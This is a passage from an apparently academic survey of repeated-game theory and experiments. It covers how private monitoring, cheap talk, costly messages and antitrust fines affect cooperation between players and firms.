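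If players instead report only every third round and punish only if all three signals were bad, a single defection raises the chance of punishment from 0.2³ = 0.008 to 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032. To deter it, the punishment must take away 10/0.024 ≈ 417 points. Honest cooperators are punished with probability 0.008, so they still lose 3.3 points on average, but over three rounds instead of one.

The players must keep their signals to themselves until the end, because a player who learned that the first signal was good could defect safely in the next two rounds. They must also be very patient. At δ = 0.75, the difference between cooperation and permanent defection is only 40 points, far less than the 417-point punishment needed.

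### Patient players can talk with their moves

These theorems show that talk is enough for cooperation, but not that players need it. Whether a folk theorem holds under private monitoring without talk remained an open question for years. In 2002, Michihiro Kandori called it one of the best-known open questions in economic theory.

An important step was to pool many weak signals. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, illustrates this with a signal that is good with probability 0.6 if the partner cooperates and 0.3 if the partner defects. One signal reveals little, but over a year of daily signals, a partner who always cooperates produces about 219 good ones and a partner who always defects about 110, so chance will almost never make one look like the other.

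Matsushima's *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2004) uses this idea to prove a folk theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma, however inaccurate the signals are. The proof assumes that, given the players' moves, one player's signal carries no information about the other's. Otherwise you could work out from your own signals that your partner's record of you is already good, and defect for the rest of the review period.

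Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022) removed the assumption for two-player games. If each player can receive enough different signals, sufficiently patient players can reach any payoffs the folk theorem allows, for almost every way moves might generate those signals. They need neither talk nor a shared random draw.

Sugaya (2011), an earlier version under the same title, explains the construction. The players divide the game into long phases. In each phase, a player follows either a generous plan, which gives the partner a high payoff, or a harsh plan, which gives the partner a low payoff. At the start of a phase, both plans are equally good for the player choosing, whatever the partner has seen. A player who has seen many bad signals can therefore switch to the harsh plan without guessing whether the partner expects it.

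Within a phase, the players do need to exchange information. They settle at the beginning who will be generous, and at the end they report what they saw. The proof first assumes that they can talk, then replaces the words with moves. For example, a player could send one message by cooperating for a long stretch and another by defecting, and the partner would infer the message from the noisy signals. So the players in Sugaya's theorem still communicate, but through their actions instead of a separate channel for talk. The payoff they lose by doing so becomes negligible as δ approaches one.

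Cooper and Kagel's teams led by example, which is a crude way of sending messages through moves. In the example game at δ = 0.75, play lasts only four rounds on average, which is too short for a long exchange of such messages.

Talk also reduces the number of signals the proofs require. In a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, Sugaya's 2011 proof needs at least six possible signals for each player. With cheap talk, the 2012 proof needs only two to cover all payoffs better than mutual defection.

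### When patience is limited

Awaya and Krishna ask what players can achieve at a fixed δ. Their simplest example fits the payoffs of the example game. It can be illustrated with two technicians who each report whether a batch of samples is type A or type B, where the two types are equally likely. A technician who cooperates does the test and gets the right answer 99% of the time, while one who defects guesses.

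You can't tell from your own result whether your partner did the test, because you get A half the time and B half the time either way. You can learn a lot by comparing the two results, since they agree 98% of the time if you both did the test and half the time if either of you guessed.

Without talk, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, however patient the players are. Your actions don't change the odds of what your partner sees, so they can't change how your partner treats you later.

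With talk, players can announce their results simultaneously, cooperate as long as every pair of announcements has matched, and defect forever after a mismatch. At δ = 0.75, each player expects about 358 points from cooperating, slightly less than 360 because honest results occasionally differ. A player who guesses once gets 100 points, then faces a 50% chance of permanent defection, and so expects 100 + 0.75 × (0.5 × 358 + 0.5 × 320) ≈ 354 points. Cooperating is better, and the comparison does not depend on S.

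Honesty is also in each player's interest. If you did the test and got A, your partner almost certainly got A too, so saying B would almost certainly end the cooperation. If you guessed, you have an even chance of matching your partner's announcement whatever you say, so lying gains you nothing.

A player's move usually has some effect on the other's signals, so Awaya and Krishna also prove a general result. They define η as the most that one player's change of move can shift the probability of any set of signals the other might see. If η is small, a player who defects in every round barely changes how the partner behaves. An equilibrium must give each player at least the payoff from always defecting, which limits how much cooperation it can contain.

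One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2 a round, mutual defection 0, a lone defector 3 and a lone cooperator −1. Two players who earn equal amounts without talking can average at most

12ηδ²/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.8 and η = 0.02, that is 0.768. If the players' signals also differ only 2% of the time when both cooperate, an equilibrium with talk gives each player 1.887. Awaya and Krishna had reached a similar conclusion in 2016 for two firms that compete on price and see only their own sales.

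### A worked example

Awaya (2021), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes the argument in a continuous-time model where players can change their moves at short, regular intervals. With the rescaled payoffs, mutual cooperation pays 1 per unit of time and mutual defection pays 0. Both g and l are 1, as in the example game with S = 70. The interest rate r is 0.05. If the unit of time is a month, this is equivalent to a game with a 5% monthly chance of ending, which lasts 20 months on average.

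Now and then a signal arrives, and each player sees only their own. In Awaya's main example the rates are:

| | Both cooperate | Somebody defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Signals to each player, per month (η)** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Times that only one player gets a signal, per month (γ)** | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| **Chance that the other player got one too, given that you did** | 97.5% | 75% |

Here η is the arrival rate of signals; Awaya and Krishna use the same letter for their measure of monitoring quality. Each player gets a signal about every five months, whatever the players do. Exactly one player gets a signal in about one month in a hundred if both cooperate, and in about one month in ten if either defects.

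Awaya makes three assumptions:

- **Single signals are too noisy to use.** Defecting earns at least 1 extra a month. It can be punished only through its effect on the partner's signals, and the most that a signal could change your future total is 3 × 20 = 60, since payoffs run from −1 to 2 a month. Defecting therefore always pays if it changes the partner's arrival rate by less than 1/60 ≈ 0.017. In the example it doesn't change the rate at all.
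- **Disagreement is good enough evidence.** Suppose any disagreement leads to permanent defection. Cooperation is then worth 1/(0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 16.7 in total. Defecting raises the rate of disagreement by 0.09 a month, which costs 0.09 × 16.7 = 1.5 a month and gains only 1.
- **Signals usually arrive together.** If you get a signal, your partner is more likely than not to have got one too, whatever the two of you did.

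Without talk, permanent defection is the only equilibrium under the first assumption if the intervals between moves are short enough. In the example, this is true for intervals of any length.

With talk, each player announces at every interval whether a signal has arrived, and a disagreement can trigger punishment. To deter a defection that gains 1 a month and adds 0.09 disagreements a month, each disagreement must make a player lose 1/0.09 ≈ 11.1 on average. Players who cooperate have 0.01 disagreements a month, so they lose about 0.11 a month and keep 0.89. Permanent defection after every disagreement would make them lose more than 11.1, so they use it only 62.5% of the time, which they can decide with a jointly controlled lottery. In the example game, 0.89 corresponds to about 88.9 points a round, while full cooperation gives 90. Awaya proves that the best equilibrium with talk gives at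 least this much as the intervals between moves shrink.

Players will report honestly because a report affects only whether the two reports agree, and both players want them to agree. If you got a signal, your partner got one too with probability 97.5% if you both cooperated and 75% if somebody defected, so reporting the signal is more likely to produce a match than denying it. If you got none, your partner almost certainly got none either, because signals are rare in any short interval, so reporting none is again the better choice.

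The truth is therefore the best report after every combination of moves, including a player's own defection. A defector can't hide the defection by lying, and even with honest reports, defecting makes disagreements ten times as frequent. The players must report simultaneously, because a player who heard the other's report first could copy it.

### Why the two results are compatible

Sugaya holds the signals fixed and lets the players become more patient. Awaya and Krishna hold patience fixed and consider signals that are individually noisy but closely matched when both players cooperate. Their formula shows that the two results are compatible. With η = 0.02, the upper bound on payoffs without talk is 0.768 at δ = 0.8, but it rises with δ and passes 2, the payoff from full cooperation, at about δ = 0.90, after which it no longer restricts payoffs.

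Awaya's model behaves similarly. In a second example, signals arrive slightly more often when players defect, at a rate of 0.205 a month if one defects and 0.21 if both do. The proof that players who cannot talk must defect works at an interest rate of 0.05 but fails below 0.03. Cooperation without talk may still be impossible at those lower rates. Sugaya's proof that patient players can cooperate without talk does not apply, because it needs more than the two possible signals each player has here.

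In the technicians example and Awaya's main example, a player's move has no effect on what the other sees, so silent players must defect however patient they are. These examples don't contradict Sugaya's theorem, which excludes exact coincidences of this kind.

*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a single limit on the strength of players' incentives that depends on patience, the precision of monitoring and how much payoffs vary. This suggests there is no general answer to whether players need to talk. They might not need to if they interact for thousands of rounds, but they probably do if the game is expected to last four rounds and signals are poor.

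### When talk cannot help

These results depend on the players' signals being more alike when both cooperate. In another of Awaya and Krishna's examples, the signals match if both players defect and are independent coin flips otherwise. A player can then defect and announce the result of a coin toss instead of the real signal. The announcements look just as they would after cooperation, so the other player can't detect the defection, and permanent defection is the only equilibrium with or without talk.

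In some other games, private signals let players coordinate without talking. Awaya and Krishna describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which two players who choose the same move get 10 each, compared with an average of 7 in the only equilibrium of the one-shot game. They also each privately receive the same signal, which names a move for the next round. By following it, they keep matching. A player who deviates no longer knows what the other will play next and does worse. This doesn't work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player gains by defecting whatever the other does.

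Even where talk helps, babbling remains an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with honest reports is vulnerable to renegotiation. When the reports disagree, somebody may have defected, but the players can't tell who. With no obvious offender to punish alone, Awaya's players punish each other. Both would rather forget the disagreement, and since both expected cooperation, each has good reason to think it was an accident. The equilibrium therefore fails Farrell and Maskin's test of weak renegotiation-proofness, as grim trigger does.

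People may also find it hard to use disagreement between signals as evidence. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) showed both signals to both players, so neither could lie about them. More than half of their participants based their moves on whether the signals matched, but they cooperated no more than a control group whose signals were independent.

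## Does talk sustain cooperation under noise in experiments?

Under noisy monitoring, talk can help players settle on cooperation before play starts and, during play, compare what they have seen. Dvorak and Fehrler separated these two effects in an experiment with 458 participants at the University of Konstanz, letting some pairs chat once and others before every round.

### One game, three kinds of monitoring

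Participants played seven supergames with δ = 0.8, each with a new partner. After both players moved, a computer sent each a signal of the other's move that was wrong one time in ten. After a good signal, a cooperator earned 30 points and a defector 37; after a bad one, they earned 0 and 17. Players averaged 27 points a round when both cooperated and 19 when both defected. When only one defected, the defector averaged 35 and the cooperator 3, so g is 1 and l is 2.

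These payoffs were the same in all three monitoring conditions, which differed only in what players saw. Under perfect monitoring, players saw the actual moves and the signals. Under public monitoring, they saw both signals, and under private monitoring, they saw only the signal of their partner's move. In each condition, some pairs could not talk, some had a free two-minute chat before the first round, and some had that chat plus 40 seconds of chat before every later round.

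Noisy information makes cooperation riskier even when average payoffs stay the same. Two players who follow grim trigger and see the actual moves expect 5 × 27 = 135 points each. A player who always defects against grim trigger expects 35 + 4 × 19 = 111, so cooperating gains 24 points. With public signals, a grim trigger that reacts to any bad signal has a 19% chance of ending cooperation by accident in each cooperative round, and the gain shrinks to about 5.5 points. The loss from playing grim trigger against a partner who always defects rises only from 16 points to about 17. So p* rises from 0.40 to 0.76.

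| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest δ at which grim trigger is an equilibrium** | 0.50 | 0.65 | none |
| **p*** | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| **Lowest δ for a semi-grim equilibrium** | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| **Lowest δ for any equilibrium of that family** | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row covers all equilibria in which players look back one round and randomize to keep each other indifferent, as in semi-grim.

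With δ at 0.8, these measures predict more cooperation under perfect monitoring than under public or private monitoring. Without talk, subjects did not cooperate more under perfect monitoring. In the last three supergames, 38% opened by cooperating under perfect monitoring, 28% under public and 43% under private, and the average rates over all rounds did not differ either. Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette had also found no difference, in games that favoured cooperation more. Cooperation falls as p* rises within one kind of monitoring, but p* seems a poor guide for comparing different kinds.

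### One chat or many?

A single chat before the first round greatly raised cooperation in all three conditions. The figures in the table are in percentage points and come from the 2018 working paper.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain from one chat, all supergames** | 53 | 39 | 44 |
| **Gain from one chat, last three supergames** | 66 | 44 | 54 |
| **Fall in cooperation over 11 rounds, one chat** | 10 | 31 | 35 |
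| **Fall in cooperation over 11 rounds, chat before every round** | 0 | 8 | less than 1 |

Pairs who could talk started well whatever they could see. At least 78% of participants cooperated in the first round in every condition with chat, and at least 91% did so in the last three supergames. The difference came later, when noisy signals began to arrive. (The falls compare the first rounds of all seven supergames with the late rounds of the one or two that lasted long enough. Supergames had the same lengths in every condition, so this shouldn't affect the comparison between them.)

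Chatting before every round raised overall cooperation further than chatting once did under all three kinds of monitoring, by as much as 17 points under public monitoring. Over all supergames, this gain was not reliably larger with noise than without. By the last supergame, though, pairs who had chatted only once cooperated as much as pairs who could keep talking if they saw each other's moves, but less if they saw noisy signals.

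The evidence on stability is weaker for experienced players. In the last three supergames, cooperation still fell by 36 points with one chat under both kinds of noise, compared with 12 or 13 points with repeated chat. But the difference between the trends was no longer significant under public monitoring (one-sided p = 0.18) and only weakly significant under private monitoring (p = 0.08). In their 2024 article, Dvorak and Fehrler conclude that one chat is enough for high and stable cooperation when players see each other's moves, and that repeated talk is important when they do not.

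A likely reason is that pairs with one chat had no plan for false alarms. When both players cooperate, at least one gets a bad signal in 19% of rounds, so a pair has only a 12% chance of getting through ten rounds without a false alarm. Yet the chats rarely addressed this. In the last three supergames, 49% to 67% of participants with one chat proposed mutual cooperation, but at most 3% hinted at a punishment for defection and fewer than 1% threatened to defect forever.

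### What players do after a bad signal

A lenient strategy does not punish the first sign of defection, and a forgiving one returns to cooperation after punishing. The appendix to the published article estimates how many participants used lenient or forgiving strategies in the last three supergames. The working paper estimates how often a player cooperated after two histories. Under noisy monitoring, "partner defected" means the player saw a bad signal.

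| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient or forgiving strategies** | | | |
| No chat | 46% | 34% | 45% |
| One chat | 77% | 79% | 87% |
| Chat before every round | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| **Cooperation after "I cooperated, partner defected"** | | | |
| No chat | 26% | 43% | 43% |
| One chat | 56% | 68% | 59% |
| Chat before every round | 57% | 79% | 73% |
| **Cooperation after "we both defected"** | | | |
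| No chat | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| One chat | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Chat before every round | 75% | 34% | 37% |

One chat was enough to make players much more lenient and nearly eliminate the always-defect strategy. Dvorak and Fehrler estimate that without chat, 42% of participants used this strategy under perfect monitoring, 61% under public monitoring and 50% under private monitoring. With one chat, the estimate was 2% or less in every condition.

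But pairs who had fallen into mutual defection after one chat almost never got out of it unless they could talk again. The gap was largest under perfect monitoring, where the escape rate was 75% with repeated chat and zero with one chat, but this comparison is also the least certain. The 75% has a standard error of 25 percentage points, about what three independent observations would give, because pairs who saw each other's moves and could talk hardly ever defected together. The figures under noise are smaller but more precise, with standard errors of 11 or 12 points for repeated chat and 3 or 4 for one chat.

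The rise in leniency may also explain why cooperation survived without threats that would deter a selfish player. A partner who ignores three out of four bad signals is easy to exploit, but most participants did not try. More than nine in ten cooperated again after a round in which they had cooperated and seen a good signal.

### What players say after a bad signal

Dvorak and Fehrler chose payoffs for which truthful reports can be part of an equilibrium under private monitoring, with a punishment that lowers the accused player's payoff by about 27 points and leaves the accuser no better or worse off. Participants did not agree on such a scheme, but among pairs with private monitoring who could keep talking, 95% of players' reports about their signals were correct. These players mentioned only about a third of the bad signals they saw, though they mentioned 64% of those that interrupted a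 run of cooperation.

Players often revealed their action and signal by reporting their payoff. A player who wrote that they had earned 0 points revealed that they had cooperated and seen a bad signal.

In the theory, reporting a bad signal starts a punishment, but in the experiment it seems to have helped players cooperate afterward. Dvorak and Fehrler's estimates imply that, after a bad signal under private monitoring, both players cooperated about 32% of the time if neither reported anything relevant, and about 66% of the time if the player who had seen the signal reported it. The report may not explain all of this difference, because players who meant to go on cooperating may have been more willing to mention the signal.

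Accused players could reply that they had cooperated. Under private monitoring, 30% of those who had cooperated made this claim, compared with 8% of those who had defected. A denial was therefore some evidence of innocence, even though 39% of denials were false because many of the bad signals were accurate. Only 3% of the defectors confessed.

After a first bad signal, only 14% of players under private monitoring and 5% under public monitoring accused their partner of cheating, and fewer than 1% attacked the partner verbally. Most players who were cheated in Cooper and Kühn's pricing game told off the cheater, but they knew for certain what had happened, whereas here the partner might have been innocent. Under private monitoring, 8% of players responded to the bad signal by telling their partner that they trusted them, which players almost never wrote after a good signal.

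Repeated talk must do more than exchange information. Under public monitoring, both players already saw both signals, so they could only report their own moves. They did this in 11% of chats after the first round, yet repeated chat helped them at least as much as it helped pairs with private signals. For publicly monitored pairs, small talk and off-topic chat was associated with a return to cooperation. The estimates imply that both players cooperated after a bad signal about 65% of the time if they had chatted this way, and 47% if they had not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that staying on friendly terms may matter as well as comparing evidence.

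### A single statement instead of a chat

Free chat mixes agreements, excuses, evidence and friendliness. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) limited talk to one statement per round, "I chose A" or "I chose B". The 312 participants at the University of Nottingham played supergames with δ = 7/8, and the computer reversed one move in eight. Players saw their partner's move after any reversal, but not the move their partner had intended.

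Participants picked the message and the move on the same screen, and the message always arrived as written. Because it arrived with the move, players could use it only to tell their partner whether a defection had been an accident, not to agree on anything beforehand.

Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3 in one version and 4 in the other. Once errors are taken into account, g and l are both 2 with the low return. With the high return they are both 1, as in the example game with S = 70. If players could see intentions, grim trigger would be an equilibrium in both versions. If they see only the noisy moves, it needs a δ of at least 0.70 with the high return and 0.91 with the low return, and 0.91 is more than 7/8. Even with the high return, p* is about 0.57, so grim trigger is not risk-dominant.

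If everyone sent honest messages and believed the ones they received, cooperation would therefore be an equilibrium in the low-return game too. But a selfish player who defects has an incentive to claim to have cooperated.

A draft of the article, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), gives these results:

| | First-round cooperation | Cooperation in all rounds | Messages matching the sender's choice |
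|---|---|---|---|
| **High return, no messages** | 47% | 33% | – |
| **High return, messages** | 60% | 44% | 78% |
| **Low return, no messages** | 39% | 25% | – |
| **Low return, messages** | 28% | 21% | 68% |

With the high return, messages significantly raised cooperation both in the first round and over all rounds. With the low return, messages lowered cooperation, but the fall was only marginally significant in the first round (p = 0.06) and not significant over all rounds (p = 0.31), although the published version states that messages reduced overall cooperation.

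Most messages were honest, but more than nine in ten participants lied at least once. Nearly all the lies came from participants who had chosen to defect but claimed to have cooperated. The share of honest messages was higher with the high return, mainly because participants defected less often. Those who had chosen to defect admitted it about 60% of the time in both versions.

How believable an excuse is also depends on the rate of cooperation. In the low-return game, subjects chose to cooperate and said so in 20% of all choices, and the computer reversed one in eight of these, or 2.5% of all choices. In another 32%, they chose to defect and claimed to have cooperated, and the computer left seven in eight of these unchanged, or 28% of all choices. So when a partner's move came out as a defection and the partner's message was "I chose A", the message was true only about one time in twelve.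 In the high-return game, it was true about one time in four.

Players were more forgiving when the return to cooperation was high. After a defection that came with a claim to have cooperated, 33% of players in the high-return game cooperated and said so, compared with 14% in the low-return game. In the high-return game, players forgave such a defection 52% of the time if the partner had cooperated and said so the round before, but only 16% of the time if the partner had also defected and claimed to have cooperated in that round. If the partner had cooperated and said so the round before but then admitted to defecting, players forgave the defection 32% of the time.

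Participants who always opened by cooperating and saying so earned more than the others only in the high-return game with messages, where they averaged 0.99 points a round against 0.87. They lost points to liars but made up for it by continuing to cooperate with partners whose defections really were accidents. In the low-return game, the 14% of participants who always opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated did best, earning 0.45 points a round against 0.25 for the rest.

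Arechar and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. With the high return, people hold back because they are unsure of each other, and mostly honest messages make cooperating worth the risk. With the low return, cooperation is not an equilibrium, so "I meant to cooperate" isn't credible, and the messages may make people more suspicious.

The explanation fits their data, but it can't be a general rule about talk. In Kartal and Müller's Vienna experiment, chat greatly raised cooperation in a game where selfish players could not sustain it. Participants there could discuss what to do before they moved. The Nottingham participants had a button they could use for little except excusing a defection, and an excuse is also the most useful message for someone who plans to defect. That may be why even the gain in the high-return game, 11 points over all rounds, was much smaller than the gains of 39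 to 53 points that a single chat produced in Konstanz.

### Signals that expose a defector

In both experiments, a bad signal never proved that the other player had defected. Awaya and Krishna's theory relies on players getting better evidence by comparing two signals, which agree more often when both cooperate. Bao and colleagues tested whether people can use such evidence. Their 136 participants in Konstanz played with δ = 0.8, g = l = 0.8 and signals that were wrong one time in five. All participants saw both signals and could chat for two minutes before each supergame.

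In one group, two players who chose the same move always got the same signal, whether or not it was correct. If their moves differed, the computer drew the signals independently. A lone defection produced different signals 68% of the time, and a cooperator who saw two different signals knew that the partner had defected. In the control group, the signals were always independent.

When signals are correlated, a grim trigger that reacts only to a mismatch never goes off while both players cooperate, and it is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.54. In the control group, the ordinary grim trigger is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.81, just above the 0.8 used in the experiment. Bao and colleagues therefore preregistered the prediction that people would cooperate more when the signals were correlated.

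Correlated signals did not raise cooperation, which was 78% with them and 79% without. Over the first five rounds of the last three supergames, cooperation fell by 19 points with correlated signals and by 9 points without.

People understood why the correlation mattered. An estimated 40% followed the grim trigger that reacts to a mismatch, and another 16% followed a version of tit for tat that does the same. But they used the information poorly. The table gives the share of cooperators in one round who cooperated again in the next.

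| Signals in the last round | Correlated signals | Independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| **Both good** | 95% | 91% |
| **Partner's bad, own good** | 33% | 79% |
| **Both bad** | 71% | 86% |
| **Partner's good, own bad** | 83% | 95% |

With correlated signals, the pair of signals in the second row proves that the partner defected. Two thirds of players punished the defection, and many of them never cooperated again. With independent signals, the same pair may be an accident, and four in five players did not punish it. Since a few participants in each group did defect, players who could be certain of a defection punished more often, and this extra punishment cancelled the benefit of no longer punishing innocent partners.

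Players with correlated signals also made some mistakes. A mismatch in which the partner's signal is good and one's own is bad proves a defection just as surely as the reverse, but 83% went on cooperating after it. Such rounds are rare, so this estimate is imprecise (standard error 22 points). Even so, some players seem to have reacted to the partner's bad signal and not to the mismatch.

The control group's cooperation is harder to explain. About three quarters of its members behaved as if they always cooperated, and against such a partner a defector earns 34 points a round instead of 26. Players who care only about points should therefore defect, but only about one in eight always did. Bao and colleagues suggest that chatting beforehand may connect people and make them care more about each other. Cooperation in the control group was already so high that better evidence could add little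 to it. A stricter test would set δ further below the control group's threshold or prevent players from chatting.

The experiment also does not test the role that Awaya and Krishna give to talk, because participants who could see both signals had nothing to report. An earlier plan for the project, *Exchanging Private Information to Sustain Cooperation in Noisy, Indefinitely Repeated Interactions* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2020), also included private monitoring, but the 2024 paper does not test it.

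In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, pairs with private monitoring had to decide what to report, and they mostly reported truthfully. But their signals were independent, so a player could not catch a false report by comparing it with their own signal. These experiments do not test how people would report signals that should match if they knew that a mismatch could end cooperation for good.

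## What changes when talking is costly or illegal?

If a promise to play grim trigger is believed, an honest speaker gains more from it than a liar does, so the right cost for making the promise would deter liars but not honest speakers. Talking may be costly because someone charges for it or because it is illegal, as it is for firms that want to agree on prices.

### What a fee can prove

In the example game with δ = 0.75, suppose again that players consider only grim trigger and always defect. Before the first round, you can pay 30 points to promise grim trigger. If you don't pay and always defect, you get at least 320 points. If you pay and then always defect, you get at most 340 − 30 = 310. Paying and then defecting is worse whatever your partner does, so a partner who thinks you are rational can rule it out. If you pay, your partner expects grim trigger and plays it too, and you get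 360 − 30 = 330 points, 10 more than from mutual defection without paying.

Any fee for talking between 20 and 40 points would make a promise to cooperate credible. Compared with mutual defection, a player gains 40 points by playing grim trigger with a partner who does the same, but only 20 by defecting on that partner. A liar would pay a fee below 20, and nobody would pay a fee above 40.

The range is the same whether S is 70 or 0. But the fee shifts some of the risk to the speaker, who has to trust the listener to follow the argument. With S = 70, paying 30 points is better than settling for 320 only if the speaker is at least 80% sure that the listener will respond with grim trigger. With S = 0, the speaker has to be 92% sure.

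### Money that nobody burns

The words of the promise don't matter here, since publicly destroying 30 points would prove the same thing. Game theorists call this burning money. It relies on forward induction, which Catonini's players also use to work out why a partner has broken an agreement. *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction* (van Damme, 1989) gave an early example. *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992) independently reached a general and stranger result, that merely having the option to burn money can be enough.

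In their example, two players want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. One equilibrium gives the first player 5 and the second player 1, the other reverses these payoffs, and both get nothing if they fail to coordinate. The first player can burn 2 beforehand. Burning 2 and then aiming for the second player's preferred equilibrium would earn at most −1, so a first player who burns must be aiming for the 5, and can count on 3 after subtracting the 2. If the first player burns nothing, the second player can infer that the first player is still aiming for the 5, since the first player wouldn't give up 3 for an outcome worth at most 1. The first player therefore gets the 5 without burning anything.

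In the example game, a single fee of 30 doesn't get this far. Paying it secures 330 points, but a player who pays nothing and defects could still hope for 340, so silence proves nothing. A smaller fee closes the gap. Suppose you can pay 0, 15 or 30:

- If you pay 30, your partner knows that you will play grim trigger, so you can secure 330.
- If you pay 15 and defect, you get at most 325. A payment of 15 is therefore also proof, and you can secure 345.
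- If you pay nothing and defect, you get at most 340. Paying nothing is now proof too, and you get 360.

Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that if one player can publicly burn money before the game, iterated elimination of weakly dominated strategies leaves only that player's favourite outcome. The result requires that the other player cannot burn money, that the possible amounts are finely enough spaced, and that the favourite outcome is an equilibrium in which either player would lose by deviating alone.

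Those conditions are demanding. The repeated game has many more than two strategies, and the payer's favourite equilibrium need not be mutual cooperation. A player who pays 45 points can't be hoping for the 360 from mutual cooperation, because 360 − 45 = 315 is less than mutual defection yields. But the player could be hoping that the partner will tolerate being exploited for one round, which is worth 370. A large payment may therefore be a demand for the bigger share. A player who pays 30 might also plan to defect once and be forgiven, which would earn 370 − 30 = 340.

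Ben-Porath and Dekel's main worry is that usually both players can burn money. In their stag hunt example, each player can burn 1.5 before choosing. Repeatedly deleting strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another then removes almost nothing. Both players may burn money and still fail to cooperate, because each expected cooperation only if they alone burned. Ben-Porath and Dekel also cite Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people don't see burning money as relevant to the game.

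Mutual defection also remains a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If your partner will always defect whether or not you pay, your best response is to neither pay nor cooperate. Only a partner who reasons by forward induction has reason to respond to the payment.

### What does silence mean?

Other definitions of forward induction do better when both players can pay, because they start from the equilibrium that players expect. Under the definition in Govindan and Wilson's *On Forward Induction* (2009), a player who sees something unexpected considers only strategies that could have been optimal for the other player in some equilibrium with the expected outcome.

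Suppose you and your partner both expect that neither will pay and both will defect. If you unexpectedly pay 30, you must be hoping for at least the 320 points you gave up, which only grim trigger could earn you. Your partner should therefore cooperate. This gives you a reason to pay, so mutual defection is no longer stable.

Suppose you and your partner both expect to pay 30 points and then cooperate, for 330 points each, but you pay nothing. Your partner should infer that you hope to earn at least 330. Defecting would earn you that much only if you were at least 50% sure that your partner would cooperate anyway. With S = 70, cooperating at a 50% belief earns 335, so if you were that confident, you would do better by cooperating. Your partner can therefore conclude that you intend to cooperate, and neither of you needs to pay. With S = 0, cooperating at a 50% belief earns only 300, so you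 may well be planning to defect. Your partner then has a reason to punish you for not paying, and the two of you may have to keep paying.

### Experiments with costly messages

Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, tested how people interpret silence, with 250 participants in Pittsburgh. Participants played a stag hunt 40 times with randomly chosen partners. The safe action paid 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky action paid 1,000 if both chose it and nothing otherwise, so a player had to be 80% sure that the other would choose it, as in the example game with S = 0. In some sessions both players could first announce an action or say nothing, and an announcement cost 0, 10, 100 or 300 points.

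| | Announced the risky action | Chose the risky action | Chose it when neither player had sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages possible** | – | 42% | 42% |
| **Free messages** | 89% | 87% | too few cases |
| **Cost 10** | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| **Cost 100** | 11% | 76% | 72% |
| **Cost 300** | 5% | 28% | 23% |

A cost of 10 points, less than half a cent, stopped most people from sending messages, but they coordinated almost as well as when messages were free. At 300 points, more than the 200 that a message could gain, coordination collapsed. Forward induction predicts this pattern. When a message costs less than 200, a player who stays silent and plays safe earns 800 points but could have earned more by sending the message and coordinating, so silence can't signal a plan to play safe. The pattern appeared from the first round, so people did not learn it by first using messages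 and then dropping them.

Blume and colleagues note that people could also naturally infer that a player who won't pay for a message isn't committed to the risky action, but people did not behave as if they believed this. The experiment did not test whether a cost deters liars, because someone planning to play safe in this game gains nothing by misleading the other player. Blume and colleagues also expect the result to fail in larger groups, and found that infrequent messages did more harm in games with nine players. Earlier tests of forward induction had mixed results. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller found support for Ben-Porath and Dekel's prediction when they presented the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they presented it as a single table of strategies.

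When two firms compete on price, each can gain by lying. In *Do Antitrust Laws Facilitate Collusion?*, Andersson and Wengström (2007) let pairs exchange non-binding messages in repeated price competition at no cost, a low cost or a high cost. Pairs sent fewer messages when they had to pay, but prices were significantly higher and agreements more stable. This fits the idea that a fee makes promises more believable.

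It also fits a different explanation, which McCutcheon proposed in 1997 and which Andersson and Wengström use to interpret their costs as an antitrust law. If each conversation is expensive, firms may pay to set up an agreement but not to cancel a punishment. In the example game, two rounds of mutual defection are enough to deter cheating, and each player would gain only 360 − 342.5 = 17.5 points by agreeing to skip them. If talking costs each player 20 points, they let the punishment run, but a first conversation that replaces permanent defection with cooperation is still worth 40 points to each. A moderate cost can therefore protect cooperation even when S is 0, a case in which free talk after every round would undermine it.

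### Fines for price-fixing

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to restrict competition, usually by keeping prices high. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008, *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*) studied what happens when the agreement is illegal, in an experiment with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Participants played as firms in pairs, each setting a price from 0 to 12, and a pair stayed together for another round with probability 0.85. Each firm earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9, the best joint price. A firm that undercut a price of 9 could earn 296 and leave its partner with 20.

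Before each round, the two players could negotiate a non-binding price if both agreed to talk. In one version, talking was legal. In the others, any pair that had talked had a 10% chance each round of being detected and fined 200 each, and either member could report the cartel. In one of these versions, reporters still paid the full fine. In the leniency version, a lone reporter paid nothing. In the reward version, a lone reporter received the other member's fine.

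| | Talk legal | Fines | Fines and leniency | Fines and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of pairs in a cartel** | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| **Average price in cartels** | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
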